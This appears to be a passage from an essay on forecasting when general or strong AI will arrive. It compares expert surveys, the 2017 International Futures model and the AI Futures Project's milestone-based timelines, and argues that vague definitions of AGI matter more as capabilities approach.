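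Neither milestone is quite strong AI, because both require machines to beat people at everything. But neither requires a single machine to do every task, so a huge collection of narrow systems could in principle satisfy both.

### What newer surveys have asked

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 took part, and their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI did this in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

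This is a very large error, but we can't just make all their other forecasts 28 years earlier. Mathematics is one of the areas where AI has improved most, so people who were badly wrong about it could still be roughly right about nursing.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2025, according to the review of AGI forecasting, a quarter of these experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. The question was about as clear as forecasting questions can be, so most of the disagreement must have been about AI itself.

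The panel's broader questions were harder to interpret. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked its experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the closest match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism from a forum user called titotal. The two are easy to confuse, but experts who disagree about the probability can give the same answer. One might answer 23% because they are sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and so think there is almost no chance that most of them will. Another might give that answer because they think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it.

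In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a narrower milestone, the first model to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks models could complete at that success rate would be ones that take a human expert between three and four hours.

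Todd says that AI had already reached three hours in April. This is hard to reconcile with the 70 minutes that Huxiu reported in September for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. One of the figures may be wrong, or they may come from different versions of the test. Even a forecast about a precise milestone needs a measurement that people accept.

### The International Futures model

Researchers at the University of Denver tried to calculate a date for strong AI instead of asking experts for one. Their computer model, International Futures, connects forecasts of subjects such as energy, health and trade for 186 countries. *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017) added AI to the model, divided into narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence.

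They represented narrow AI by six technologies and scored each from 0 to 10. They chose the 2015 starting scores themselves, based on test results, investment and the amount of research, and estimated the growth rates from similar information.

| Technology | Score in 2015 | What a score of 10 means | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 | Learning almost any task as well as a person, from much less data | No date in the text |
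| Computer vision | 3 | Seeing as well as a person, without being easily fooled | 9 to 10 by about 2040 |
| Language | 2 | Translating and transcribing at about human accuracy, and holding complex conversations | 9 to 10 by about 2050 |
| Internet of things (connected devices) | 2 | Smart homes and cities are normal, and people no longer worry about privacy | 9 by about 2038 |
| Robotics | 1 | Doing a wide range of tasks without specific preparation | 9 to 10 by about 2050 |
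| Reasoning and planning | 1 | Reasoning, planning and making decisions as well as a person | Slowest of the six |

In Scott and colleagues' model, general AI arrives when reasoning reaches 5 and the other five technologies reach 10. They then score machines on a scale meant to resemble human IQ. The score starts at about 60, which they describe as low human intelligence, and rises as reasoning improves. They forecast that machines would reach 60 as early as 2040, an average human score of 90 to 110 between 2046 and 2050, and 144 by about 2056. Superintelligence begins at around 180, which they expected machines to reach near 2090.

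The thresholds don't fit together very well. Language and robotics don't approach a score of 10 until about 2050, so general AI couldn't arrive in 2040 under the stated rule. In practice, the date seems to depend on reasoning alone. Scott and colleagues also describe a reasoning score of 10 as human-level ability in one place and as the point of superintelligence in another. The condition for connected devices is partly about society, and it would be strange if a machine that could do everything an adult can do didn't count as general until privacy rules improved.

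The IQ scale also has a problem, because an IQ is a person's rank among other people. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 20 million has an IQ of at least 180, or roughly 400 people alive today. These people don't "greatly" exceed human performance in nearly everything, as Scott and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires.

The forecast for language was the least accurate. Scott and colleagues called fully automated translation and transcription a "distant dream", but by 2026 ordinary chatbots could translate well and discuss almost any subject. In the model, reasoning is also the slowest technology to develop and the main obstacle to general AI, but it has become one of AI's greatest strengths, as the new mathematical proofs show. Expecting slow progress in robotics was more reasonable, since robots still struggle with jobs as simple as changing a light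 bulb. If the best models already have most human capacities at an ordinary adult's level, the forecast for average human intelligence was at least 20 years too late. Someone who thinks general AI has to include a capable robot could still defend that forecast.

Scott and colleagues found it reassuring that their dates agreed with earlier expert surveys, in which the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was usually between 2040 and 2050. But they had set many of the model's numbers by judgement, at a time when most experts had similar expectations, so the agreement was weak evidence that the dates were right. They sensibly let users speed up or slow down each technology.

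### Specific milestones instead of AGI

Todd thinks the ideal would be to stop saying "AGI" and name more precise milestones. His main example is the set that the AI Futures Project uses in its model of AI progress:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the software engineers at a company trying to build AGI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Fully automate AI research and development |
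| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, on 10 November 2026. The forecasters all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

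The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%.

They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

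| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, using only the runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

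The dates are close together but not independent, because they are based on much the same recent evidence about the same few companies. METR's estimate was also rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at only about 1.2-fold.

The main advantage of precise milestones is that a reader who disagrees with this forecast can say exactly where. Precise milestones also let people score forecasts afterwards. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026, so he was too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a whole survey in this way. Nobody could score a forecast that "AGI" would arrive in 2026, because the forecaster and the critic could each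 choose a definition that made them right.

These milestones still leave room for argument. Lifland and colleagues explain the superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI, but no company is likely to test this by trying both. They also describe top-expert-dominating AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The first could happen well before the second, because most office jobs don't require one of the world's best experts.

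The larger problem is that none of the five milestones gives a date for strong AI, so someone who follows only these forecasts could miss its arrival. An AI could reach the second milestone, automating AI research, while lacking most human capacities, such as the ability to follow a film, comfort a child or find its way around a strange town. An ordinary adult has most human capacities but couldn't do AI research, so an AI could have them too without reaching that milestone. Top-expert-dominating AI is broad enough, but its standard is far above that of strong AI.

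Forecasters' choice of milestones also depends on what they expect to drive progress. The AI Futures Project concentrates on AI research because it expects everything to speed up once AI can improve AI. Todd notes that someone who expects progress to depend mainly on revenue and computing power would choose different milestones, such as a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could use for almost any job done from home. He also considers replacing "AGI" with Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This term covers narrow systems with enormous effects, but it doesn't specify which abilities would produce those effects.

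### Far away and close up

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that a vague destination matters more as it gets closer. A driver leaving Edinburgh can head for London without an address, but will need one before reaching the city.

When Scott and colleagues wrote in 2017, it made little practical difference to forecasts whether general AI meant a machine with an IQ of 60 or 100. Both seemed decades away, and the uncertainty about when they would arrive was much larger than the gap between their arrival dates. In late 2026, the choice of definition can determine whether strong AI is already here, is likely next year or must wait for better robots.

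The AI Impacts survey poses a problem for Irving's view that a vague definition is harmless while the event is far off. A change of wording moved the median forecast by 69 years, even though both events were still distant. Vagueness is harmless that far ahead only if the events a definition could describe would happen at around the same time, and many of the researchers who pictured every occupation evidently had a much later event in mind.

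The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft fits the comparison better. A vague idea of AGI was enough for the companies in 2019, but by 2026 they had removed AGI from the payment terms.
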